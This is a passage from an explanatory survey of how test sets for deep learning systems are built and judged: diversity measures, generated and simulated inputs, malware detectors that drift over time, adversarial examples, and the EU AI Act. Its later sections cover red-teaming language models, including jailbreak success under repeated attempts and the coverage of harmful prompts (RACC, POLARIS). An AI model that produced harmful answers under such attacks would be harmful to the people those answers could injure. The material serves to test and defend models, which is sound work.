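The team compared dispersion with the mutation score, which measures how well a test set reveals faults that engineers have planted in copies of the network. Planting realistic faults requires retraining each copy, so a substitute that takes less computation would be useful. Across 129 faulty copies of classifiers for digits, house numbers and traffic signs, dispersion had a correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score. Distance-based surprise coverage had a correlation of 0.25 and took on average 36 times as long to calculate as dispersion.

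Dispersion is closer to a measure of difficulty than of diversity. The figure of 0.87 comes from a comparison that mixed ordinary test images with generated ones on which the networks did badly. Images that a network gets wrong tend to lie far from the centre of their correct class, so dispersion may partly be measuring the error rate. It also measures how far inputs are from a centre, not how much they differ from each other. A thousand near-copies of one image at distance 4 would score 4, twice as much as the varied set of three above.

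### Dependence on the feature extractor

The feature extractor determines which differences affect the diversity score. VGG-16 was trained on everyday photographs, which did little to make it represent a faint shadow on a lung, so it may produce almost identical features for two scans that differ only in that shadow. A hospital could therefore get a higher score for a test set with many kinds of scanner label than for one with many stages of a disease.

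*Foundation Model Insights and a Multi-Model Approach* (2025), a study of how to choose training images, found that features from different large image models had a cosine similarity close to 0 and concluded that they are largely independent. Diversity measures could still agree across these models, because two models may number and orient their features differently and still agree about which images are alike, just as rotating a map changes the coordinates of its points but not the distances between them. A direct test would be to rank the same test sets by diversity using several extractors and check whether the order changes. The agreement between concept entropy and geometric diversity comes close to such a test and is mildly encouraging, at least for differences between classes. For medical or industrial images, a tester should try an extractor trained on that kind of image.

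### Outliers, sample size and harm

Each new image multiplies geometric diversity by its squared distance from the rest, so the images that raise the score most are those that resemble nothing else in the set. In a pool of real camera images, these may include an image of a child in a dinosaur costume, but also a frame ruined by a transmission error. A search for maximum diversity will tend to select both, so someone has to remove the invalid images first. Also, if one corrupted frame has an extreme value for some feature, rescaling squeezes all the other images into a narrow part of that feature's range, which makes them appear more alike than they are.

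A high diversity score also does not mean that the test set is large enough. Kim and colleagues, who criticized the NLC coverage measure, grouped CIFAR-10 test images into clusters and took one image from each. On a measure that counts clusters, these 40 images were as diverse as the full test set of 10,000. But even if 40 random, independent tests all passed, the true failure rate could still be 7%. A team that keeps only the most diverse images has fewer to label but loses most of its statistical evidence.

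Finally, the differences that raise the score may not matter for safety. Two street scenes may have different buildings, skies and advertisements but pose the same easy task, while a child between parked cars may appear as only a few dark pixels. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a study of safety tests for devices that stimulate nerves through electrodes, addresses this by using one score, geometric diversity, for the input images and another for the resulting safety violations. The second score measures how the violations vary, including which electrodes exceed their limits and by how much. Both scores depend on the number of samples, so the study averages them over five random subsets of 200 violations each. The second score is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it requires running the system and clearly defining a violation.

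Without such a definition, input diversity is safest to use within a single input type. If engineers have already decided that children crossing at dusk matter, a diversity score can show whether their 300 test images contain many different children or the same few over and over. To compare two types fairly, they should use the same number of images and the same extractor, and rescale the features in the same way.

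## Producing the inputs that are missing

After comparing its test set with a list of required input types, a team has to find or make inputs for the missing types. The four main ways to do this differ most in where the correct answer for each input comes from.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Source of the correct answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | A description of the missing type | Real sensor data | People who label the data | Cost, and danger for some types |
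| Altering existing inputs | Labelled inputs and a change, such as added rain | Changed copies | The original label, if the change leaves it correct | Stays close to the originals |
| Generative models | Random numbers, often with a class name or description | New artificial images | The requested class, if the image really shows it | Invalid images and wrong labels |
| Simulation | Models of the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle | Artificial sensor data and the vehicle's reaction | The simulator, which placed every object | Differences from reality |

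### Collecting and labelling real inputs

Collecting real inputs removes any doubt about whether they could occur. Sahu and Carlan propose a four-step process for deciding what to collect. The team picks a measure of data quality, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and works out which weakness it could reveal. It then measures the test set and collects more data if the result is below target, checks whether the system does worse on the new data, and repeats the process with another measure. A coverage tool can suggest the combinations that would raise the score most, but engineers have to drop those that are too rare or too hard to find, such as Sahu and Carlan's example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. Other situations, such as a child running in front of a moving car, are too dangerous to stage.

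Labelling test images can take more effort than collecting them. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues worked with a company that looks for damage in photographs of power lines. Two people trained for about three hours to judge whether altered photographs were usable, and they still disagreed on about 13% of them. Specialists then had to review every image the two had accepted, because only a specialist could tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked after the alteration.

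Selecting images before labelling reduces this cost. Suppose a fleet has recorded a million frames, 100 of which show a child at dusk. Labelling 10,000 random frames would find one of them on average. If a rough automatic search picks out 2,000 frames that include 80 of the 100, labelling those 2,000 finds all 80 with a fifth of the work. But the 20 frames that the search misses are probably those in which the child is hardest to see. Selection tools such as DeepGD similarly tend to miss inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Spending part of the labelling budget on random frames is therefore worthwhile.

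### Altering inputs and metamorphic testing

An altered copy of an image needs no new label if the change should not affect the correct answer. Metamorphic testing uses this as a pass criterion. The tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, then checks whether they do. For a network f that steers a car from camera images, a rule for light fog could be

|f(image with light fog) − f(original image)| ≤ 2 degrees.

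If the network steers 5.0 degrees to the left on the original image, steering 5.8 degrees to the left on the foggy copy passes and 9.1 degrees fails. The rule only compares the two angles, so testers don't need to know the correct one. However, it cannot detect an error that the network makes on both images, such as steering towards a ditch. It also applies only to light fog, since fog thick enough to hide the bend leaves no clear correct angle.

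Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to three steering networks that had come second, third and sixth in a public competition. They altered road images in nine ways, including rain and fog effects from Photoshop, and used neuron coverage to guide the search for combinations. Their rule compares the output with the labelled angle:

(angle on altered image − labelled angle)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original images).

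The tester chooses λ, which produces false alarms if it is too low and hides errors if it is too high. Tian and colleagues mainly used λ = 5. They report a mean squared error of 0.06 for one network, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. The tolerance is therefore √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. If that figure is right, the rule is very lenient.

Even so, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which the team judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms after checking by hand. But 4,112 of the errors came from a single network in fog, so the total is a poor guide to the number of separate faults. The total also depends on λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the errors in rain from 6,133 to 63, but the errors in fog only from 9,018 to 2,801, which suggests that fog caused more of the large deviations.

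The team then retrained one network with some of the foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. Those images were made with the same Photoshop effect, so the network may have learned the effect without getting better in real fog.

More recent tools are designed to change less of the image. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) describes a method that alters only the regions that most influence the network's decision. The altered copies stay close to the originals, so the method is unlikely, for example, to add a child to an empty street.

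### How often generators produce invalid inputs

Generative models can produce scenes that are not in the test set, but the results may be unrecognisable or show something other than what the tester wanted. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They compared five test generators: two that change pixels, two that use generative models, and one that redraws digits as line drawings. Each generator produced images that a network classified differently from the original label. Two automatic validators and 220 people judged whether the images were valid, with two people looking at each image.

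The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images. People also found most of them recognisable, but many no longer showed the original object. For house numbers, on average only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit. Sinvad, one of the tools with a generative model, did especially badly. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so only about 8% of the reported errors were real. In many of the other cases, the network may have classified the new image correctly.

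This happens because the search favors any change that makes the network give a different answer, and turning a 5 into a readable 6 is an effective way to do that. Labels were preserved more often on ImageNet photographs, in 83% to 100% of valid images, but each tool made only 20 images there, all meant to show pizza.

Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if a person can confidently assign it to a class. This is weaker than requiring that the image could occur in the operational domain, so their figures probably overstate how many of the images are useful for a safety test.

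*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison that included a diffusion model. This kind of model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and can then turn pure noise into a new image that fits a written description. The table gives the diffusion model's results with the larger of two step sizes. An image counts as valid only if both of its human assessors accepted it.

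| Images | Reported errors | Valid | Valid and still in the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 (14%) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 (4%) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 (43%) |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 (53%) |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 (86%) |

The diffusion model did much better on photographs than on digits. For digits, older types of generator produced more usable images. But even for teddy bears, nearly half of the reported errors were unusable.

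*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, by Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), presents HyNeA, a tool that controls the diffusion model more directly. HyNeA generates an image from noise, runs the tested system on it, and adjusts a small helper network until the system makes the desired mistake. They report that it found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing generators in a similar time, and that people rated its images as up to 90% more realistic. A realistic image can still show the wrong object, so someone also has to check the labels.

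*RBT4DNN* (2025) describes a method that generates images from written requirements, which makes it a more natural fit for a list of input types. The team had no precise automatic way to check the results, so its members independently inspected random samples.

### Filtering out invalid images

Checking every generated image by hand would cancel much of the saving. Ghobari and colleagues studied this problem with 847 photographs of power-line equipment in South Korea. The company involved wanted to know how its system would perform in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow, each at three intensities, which produced 7,623 altered images. After the team removed the images on which the two labellers disagreed, only 54.2% of the rest were valid. Some of the invalid images showed a complete white-out, and others had snowflakes in implausible places.

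The HiL-TV filter compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures of similarity. A simple classifier, trained on a small set of images that people have already checked, uses these measures to predict whether the image is valid. The filter sends some of the images that the classifier labels with low confidence to a person, then retrains the classifier on the answers. When people checked 19.5% of the images, 96% of all verdicts were correct. Reaching 99% required people to check 43%.

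These are the best results from 720 runs with different settings, and the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results. All the errors were on images that no person checked, and about 5% of those images had the wrong verdict. On a public set of small car images, people had to check almost half of the images to reach 96% accuracy. The filter still saves a lot of work, but a tester should look at the image before reporting a failure.

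### Generators that share the system's gaps

A generator that learns from the same data as the tested system tends to have the same gaps. Suppose 3 of 100,000 training images show a wheelchair user. A generator that perfectly reproduced the training data's proportions would produce an average of 0.3 such images per 10,000. If the training data include no wheelchair users, the generator has no examples to learn from. It can combine familiar features in new ways, which may reveal real faults, but it will mostly miss types of input that are missing from the training data.

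Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned every generator on the tested classifier's training data. They also kept the numbers fed into each generator within the range observed during training, to avoid unrealistic images. Both choices are sensible for comparing generators, but they make the generators less likely to produce anything unfamiliar.

Automatic validators can make the problem worse, like the filter in input distribution coverage. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested were trained on the classifier's training images and rejected images they reconstructed poorly. They accepted at most 1% of the house numbers redrawn in black and white, although people judged 61% of these images valid.

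A generator trained on much broader data is a partial solution. The company with the Korean photographs could add snow because its diffusion model had learned what snow looks like from other data. A general image model has probably learned much less about rare kinds of insulator damage. HyNeA doesn't need example images of the failures it looks for, but it still depends on what its underlying diffusion model has learned.

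### Whether simulated failures recur in reality

Engineers can place any object they have a model for in a simulator, and the simulator provides the correct answer for each scene. A simulator can also show whether an error matters, because the simulated car's reaction changes what its sensors receive next. Waymo's simulated collision tests work this way.

Simulation results are useful only if the simulator resembles reality in the ways that affect the test. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce. A simulator may therefore be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but not how well it detects objects. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between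 simulation and reality. They distinguished two dangers, false confidence when a simulator is too easy and false alarms when it contains unrealistic difficulties.

An earlier experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), found both. The researchers built a small car with a camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), and a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used lidar to locate obstacles and a separate program to plan a path. They ran matching courses with the real car and in simulation. They also tried two hybrids, in which the real car received either fully simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision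 or with the car off the track.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
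| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The real and simulated cars failed at similar rates, in 7 and 5 of 29 runs respectively, but on completely different courses. All five simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulation reproduced none of the seven real ones. When the team gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles on the hard course, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so errors in detecting obstacles had caused the real failures.

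Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced every failure rate. The method looks promising, although the numbers are small and a toy car indoors is very different from a taxi on a freeway. It needs a real vehicle moving at normal speed, so a team cannot run thousands of tests overnight.

A newer study, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026), found fewer false alarms. It added small circles of noise to a wheeled robot's camera images, first in simulation and then, for some of the noise patterns, on the physical robot. When the simulation predicted a failure, the real robot failed 95% of the time, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures. So many of the predicted failures may have recurred because noise placed directly in the image is much the same in both settings,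 and fog or glare would be a harder test for a simulator.

Using several simulators can reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This saves engineers from investigating failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it discards real failures that only one or two simulators reproduce, and it cannot reveal failures that none of them reproduces.

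Physical tests are needed to find the failures that a simulator misses. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to choose which cases to run on a test track with a real vehicle. If a team takes only simulated failures to the track, it learns how many were false alarms but not how many real failures the simulator missed. It should therefore also run a random sample of the cases that passed in simulation on the track.

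## Attackers and language models: inputs that cannot be listed in advance

Collected, generated and simulated inputs help a team prepare for situations that arise by accident. An attacker instead searches for the input the system handles worst, and with a language model that input can be any text.

### The worst input instead of the average

Suppose a system handles 100 equally common types of input. It fails on 0.1% of inputs of 99 types and on half of the inputs of the last type. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%, but an attacker who discovers the weak type and sends nothing else will succeed half the time. Reweighting the test results by how often each type occurs in use doesn't help, because the attacker chooses which types to send.

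For security, the relevant quantity is therefore the maximum loss

max L(f, x) over all x in A,

where A is the set of feasible inputs, meaning those that the attacker is able to produce, and L(f, x) is the harm that results when system f receives input x. A test set T contains only some of the inputs in A, so

max L(f, x) over x in T ≤ max L(f, x) over x in A.

A finite test set gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. A severe failure shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but even after a million passes, an untested input could do worse. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof that covers every input in A. Researchers can prove such bounds for some networks when A is narrow, such as all slightly brighter or darker copies of one image. This is much harder when A is everything a person might type into a chatbot, so testers of language models generally have only lower bounds.

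An attacker who can make many attempts may also find a rare weakness by luck. If one random input in a million causes a failure, the system will almost certainly pass 10,000 random tests, but an attacker who sends a million random inputs has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

Variety helps because the maximum depends on the type of input the system handles worst. Another thousand tests of a type it handles well will probably not raise the lower bound on that maximum, but one test of a neglected type might.

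### Malware detectors and the passage of time

Malware detection shows how attackers make a test set go out of date, because the authors of malicious software keep changing it to avoid detection. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN uses a weighted sum of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, and MaMaDroid applies decision trees to patterns of function calls. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of malware that the detector catches):

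F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Earlier studies had mostly split their apps at random, so a detector could be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of similar programs, and a random split puts some members of almost every family in the training set. In real use, a detector has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also varied the share of malware, which available estimates put at 6% to 18.8% of Android apps.

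| Split | Malware in training and test sets | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By date | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| By date | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The realistic test is in the last row. The scores in the third row look good only because of the share of malware. If 90% of the test apps are malicious, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. With 10% malware, the same useless detector has an F1 of 0.18.

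Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the share of malware in the test set must be realistic, and the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period. Without the last rule, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, much as the X-ray networks recognised the hospital. They also proposed a score for a whole test period, the area under time. If F(k) is the F1 in month k, then over N months it is

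AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × (sum of (F(k) + F(k+1))/2 for k from 1 to N − 1).

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. The study's only deep learning detector, which used the same features as DREBIN, had the highest AUT at 0.64, although DREBIN scored higher for the first few months. Of the three, MaMaDroid had the highest published score.

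The extended *TESSERACT* study (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It also added Windows programs and PDF files, where change over time had less effect. Arp and colleagues (2022) published broader advice on machine learning in security, including warnings about wrong labels and biased samples.

Following all this advice is still not enough. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that obey the three rules and cover the same years, and all five detectors scored consistently higher on one of them. The higher-scoring dataset labelled an app malicious only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the other required four, and malware that many programs recognise is probably easier to detect. The higher-scoring dataset also took its harmless apps from Google Play and its malware from a separate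 collection, so the detectors may have told them apart by source.

Chow and colleagues also heard from companies that malicious programs still turn up years after they first appear. A test set that dates each app by its creation therefore puts some current threats in the wrong year.

The newest results show a larger drop. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Six detectors that examined the apps' code and permissions had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.92 on a random split. Their scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.44 on later apps, and to between 0.28 and 0.36 on even later ones. The three neural networks among the detectors held up no better than the other three methods.

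Part of this loss may be easy to repair. The AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks apps, fell much less than F1, from at least 0.97 on the random split to between 0.80 and 0.85 on the most distant apps. The detectors still ranked most malware above most harmless apps, so some of the drop in F1 may come from alarm thresholds that no longer fit, as with the sepsis model. Adding records of how each app behaves when it runs, and of how its functions call one another, raised the best F1 on the most distant apps from 0.36 to 0.48. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the table gives the best combination for each detector and test period.

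According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), any study that makes a claim about future performance should split its training and test data by date. Even this test is probably too easy, because it uses malware whose authors were mostly not trying to defeat the detector being tested. Once a detector is on sale, attackers can try new versions of their malware against it until one gets through.

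### Small changes and near-identical attacks

Image classifiers face a similar search. To make an adversarial example, the attacker starts with an image x that the network classifies correctly and looks for a barely visible change δ that does the most damage:

max L(f, x + δ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε keeps the change small. Random noise of the same size usually does far less harm than noise chosen by an attacker. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values and changing any one of them by ε shifts the network's score by 0.0001, up or down. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the total shift is typically about 0.0001 × √150,000, or 0.04. If an attacker chooses every change to push the score in the same direction, the total shift is 15. Real networks are more complicated, but this example shows how a network can pass thousands of tests with random noise and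 still fail on an attacker's noise.

A search for attacks can produce a huge number of failures that are nearly all alike. A team might take 100 photographs of road signs, make 100 altered copies of each and report results on 10,000 attacks. But the test set contains only 100 scenes and one kind of change, and the failures may all come from one fault.

Real attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera can put a large sticker on a sign, and a malware writer can rewrite most of a program as long as it still works. A more diverse test would therefore vary the kinds of change and the methods of searching for them, as well as the starting images.

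### Measuring the coverage of harmful prompts

Language models make it much harder to list the inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) can receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts that are only 20 tokens long. Testers can list kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, but a request for any of these can come in any wording, language or fictional setting. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

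Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose measuring how many safety-related concepts a set of harmful prompts reaches inside the model. They first run 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, through the model and record the activations in its middle layers. A standard statistical method then finds the 64 directions in which these activations vary most, and the team treats each direction as a concept. Some have a recognisable theme, such as deception or weapons. The strength of concept j in prompt x is

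fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, μ is its average over the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction.

Three of RACC's six measures concern single concepts. The simplest is the share of concepts that at least one test prompt activates above a threshold. Another is the share of concepts that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and the third is how many levels of strength the prompts reach. The remaining three measures concern combinations, including the share of pairs of concepts that at least one prompt activates together. The 64 concepts form 2,016 pairs, and a prompt that activates 24 concepts covers 276 of them.

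The team checked the measures by adding different kinds of prompt to a basic test set and recording how much coverage rose. The table gives averages over three models of about 7 billion parameters each and two public collections of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and ORBench. The older measures are five kinds of neuron coverage.

| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Older measures, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench | Older measures, ORBench |
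|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Reworded copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The older measures rose most when the team added harmless prompts, which fits Ren and colleagues' finding that neuron coverage barely distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. RACC did much better, but it only partly discounts repetition. On ORBench, reworded copies raised RACC's coverage 61% as much as new harmful prompts did.

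RACC also rose with the variety of harms. For sets of 100 prompts, its average coverage was 52% higher with ten categories of harm than with two, while the older measures rose by 1%. In another trial, the team used each measure to pick prompts from a pool in which half the prompts were reworded copies or harmless. Halfway through the selection on SORRY-Bench, the proportion of useful prompts was 70% with RACC and 25% with the older measures, compared with about 50% expected from random picking.

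RACC's weakness is its dependence on the calibration set. Coverage was 25% lower when the test prompts came from categories of harm missing from that set than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that RACC responds to specific meanings. But it also means that prompts for a new kind of harm may add little to the score, even though they would be the most valuable.

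A high score also doesn't mean that a prompt is dangerous. In one example, the prompt that added the most pairs of concepts was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers. RACC needs access to the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for leading models.

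### Deriving tests from written policies

Another way to list harmful requests is to start from the rules a model should follow. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, took 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. Their tool, POLARIS, uses a language model to split each policy into single prohibitions and translate them into logical statements. It then links the people, objects and actions from these statements in a network, follows random paths through the network to combine them into scenarios, and writes a prompt for each scenario. It produced 28,660 prompts in about five hours for $71.

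POLARIS wrote at least one prompt for every rule, so its coverage of the policies was 100%. The comparison with existing test sets represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers. An existing prompt counts as covered if some POLARIS prompt lies within a set distance of it, and a POLARIS prompt counts as new if no existing prompt lies that close. Isolated prompts get extra weight so that clusters of near-copies do not dominate the score. The table shows the results for four of the ten test sets.

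| Existing test set | Covered at distance 0.4 | Covered at 0.5 | Covered at 0.6 | New at 0.4 | New at 0.5 | New at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 45% | 74% | 93% | 96% | 78% | 35% |
| SORRY-Bench | 40% | 73% | 93% | 93% | 65% | 23% |
| AirBench | 29% | 68% | 95% | 81% | 35% | 6% |
| SOS-Bench | 9% | 54% | 95% | 99% | 92% | 63% |

The choice of distance limit largely determines the result. POLARIS covers 9% of SOS-Bench at a limit of 0.4 and 95% at 0.6, and a looser limit always raises coverage and lowers novelty. Nobody knows which distance corresponds to "tests the same weakness", so neither figure is very informative on its own.

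The network of scenarios also adds little to coverage. Without it, average coverage of the ten test sets fell from 60% to 55% at a distance of 0.4, and from 95% to 93% at 0.6. Most of the coverage therefore seems to come from having many prompts on the right subjects.

POLARIS found 13,722 failures in the small open model Mistral-7B, as counted by one automatic judge, compared with 108 for SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench has only a little over 400 prompts, so it could not have found thousands. On Llama 2, SOS-Bench found more failures than POLARIS (1,034 against 832).

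The main gap with respect to attackers is that policies describe forbidden results, not the tricks people use to get them. Lu and colleagues hide the harmful purpose behind innocent-looking stories, but they deliberately leave out attacks that depend on unusual formatting. They also test only single prompts, so a model could pass and still produce a forbidden result in a longer conversation. A rule tested with only one prompt has barely been tested. Mistakes in the policy, or in its translation into logic, carry over into the tests. A language model acting as judge rated 92% of the translations correct.

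Fixed sets of harmful prompts also age, because new attacks appear and developers may train on the published prompts. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, address this with a system that builds a new test set within a week for models that accept both images and text. It picks each item for how often it causes harmful answers, how much it differs from items already in the set, and how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a share p of the models gives a harmful answer, the separation score is

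−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when half the models fail and 0 when they all do. This is sensible for ranking models but risky for finding dangers, since an attack that works on every model earns nothing for separation. The score for harmfulness makes up for this only in part.

### Right once and right every time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running 18 models from leading companies several times on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form families of four close variants.

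The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five could solve at least one version of the task in every family, so the problem was more that they were inconsistent than that they couldn't do the tasks.

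Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The stricter score is still more relevant for security, because an attacker can usually try again. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A test that sends each prompt once will usually miss this weakness.

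These scores do not estimate everyday reliability, because the exam concentrates on known weak points. The original question in each family was included only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong. The team also wanted failures that would look absurd, which are not necessarily dangerous. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only exam would have missed most of them.

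### Expert attackers and monitoring

Many people in security would reply that a fixed test set is the wrong tool, and that expert attackers (often called a red team) and monitoring during use find what it misses. A red team can change its approach after each answer and try ideas that nobody has listed. The public can help too. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which the company offered $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.

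This is a strong argument for hiring attackers, but a search may find little only because the searchers were weak. Lu and colleagues compared POLARIS with an automated attacker that is rewarded for trying new things, using the same number of prompts for each. By one judge's count, the automated attacker found 2,294 failures in Qwen-7B but only 22 in Vicuna, where POLARIS found 8,045. A company that relied on the automated attacker alone would have thought Vicuna very safe. Lu and colleagues also point out that such searches do not show which rules they have tested, and a list of input types would help with that.

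Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are left. This estimate assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Since some are much harder to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones, the true number is probably higher.

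Monitoring shows what real attackers do. A system can also refuse to decide on inputs that look unfamiliar. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes methods that pick out samples a malware detector should reject instead of classifying. But monitoring finds an attack only after someone has tried it, which may be too late if one success does serious harm. It also misses attacks that nobody recognises, just as the count of Waymo's school-bus violations depended on where there were cameras. The software that looks for attacks is often a learned classifier too, so it may become less accurate over time, as malware detectors do. Once a company has released a model's weights publicly, it can no longer see most uses of the model or withdraw it.

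Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness. A team can add each attack that its experts or monitors find, along with variants with different wording and settings. It should keep most of these prompts away from the people who train the model. Kelly and colleagues have published only about 20% of their exam, which makes it harder for developers to raise a model's score by training on the questions.

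## What regulators and standards require of test data

Developers choose how varied their test data should be, unless a law, regulator or customer sets a specific requirement. The main European and US texts call for test data that represent the conditions of use. Most are not legally binding, and all leave the pass mark to the developer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is itself a law. Its rules on test data cover high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. A July 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for the products.

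The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative", without defining "sufficiently", and "to the best extent possible" complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers have to identify gaps in their data and work out how to deal with them.

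One test set can hardly be both representative and complete, but the article allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirements. A developer could therefore keep a random sample from normal operation and a separate set of rare cases.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect the system against attacks, including adversarial examples. Under Article 9, they must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. The Act therefore requires a numerical threshold but lets developers choose it, if it is appropriate to the system's purpose.

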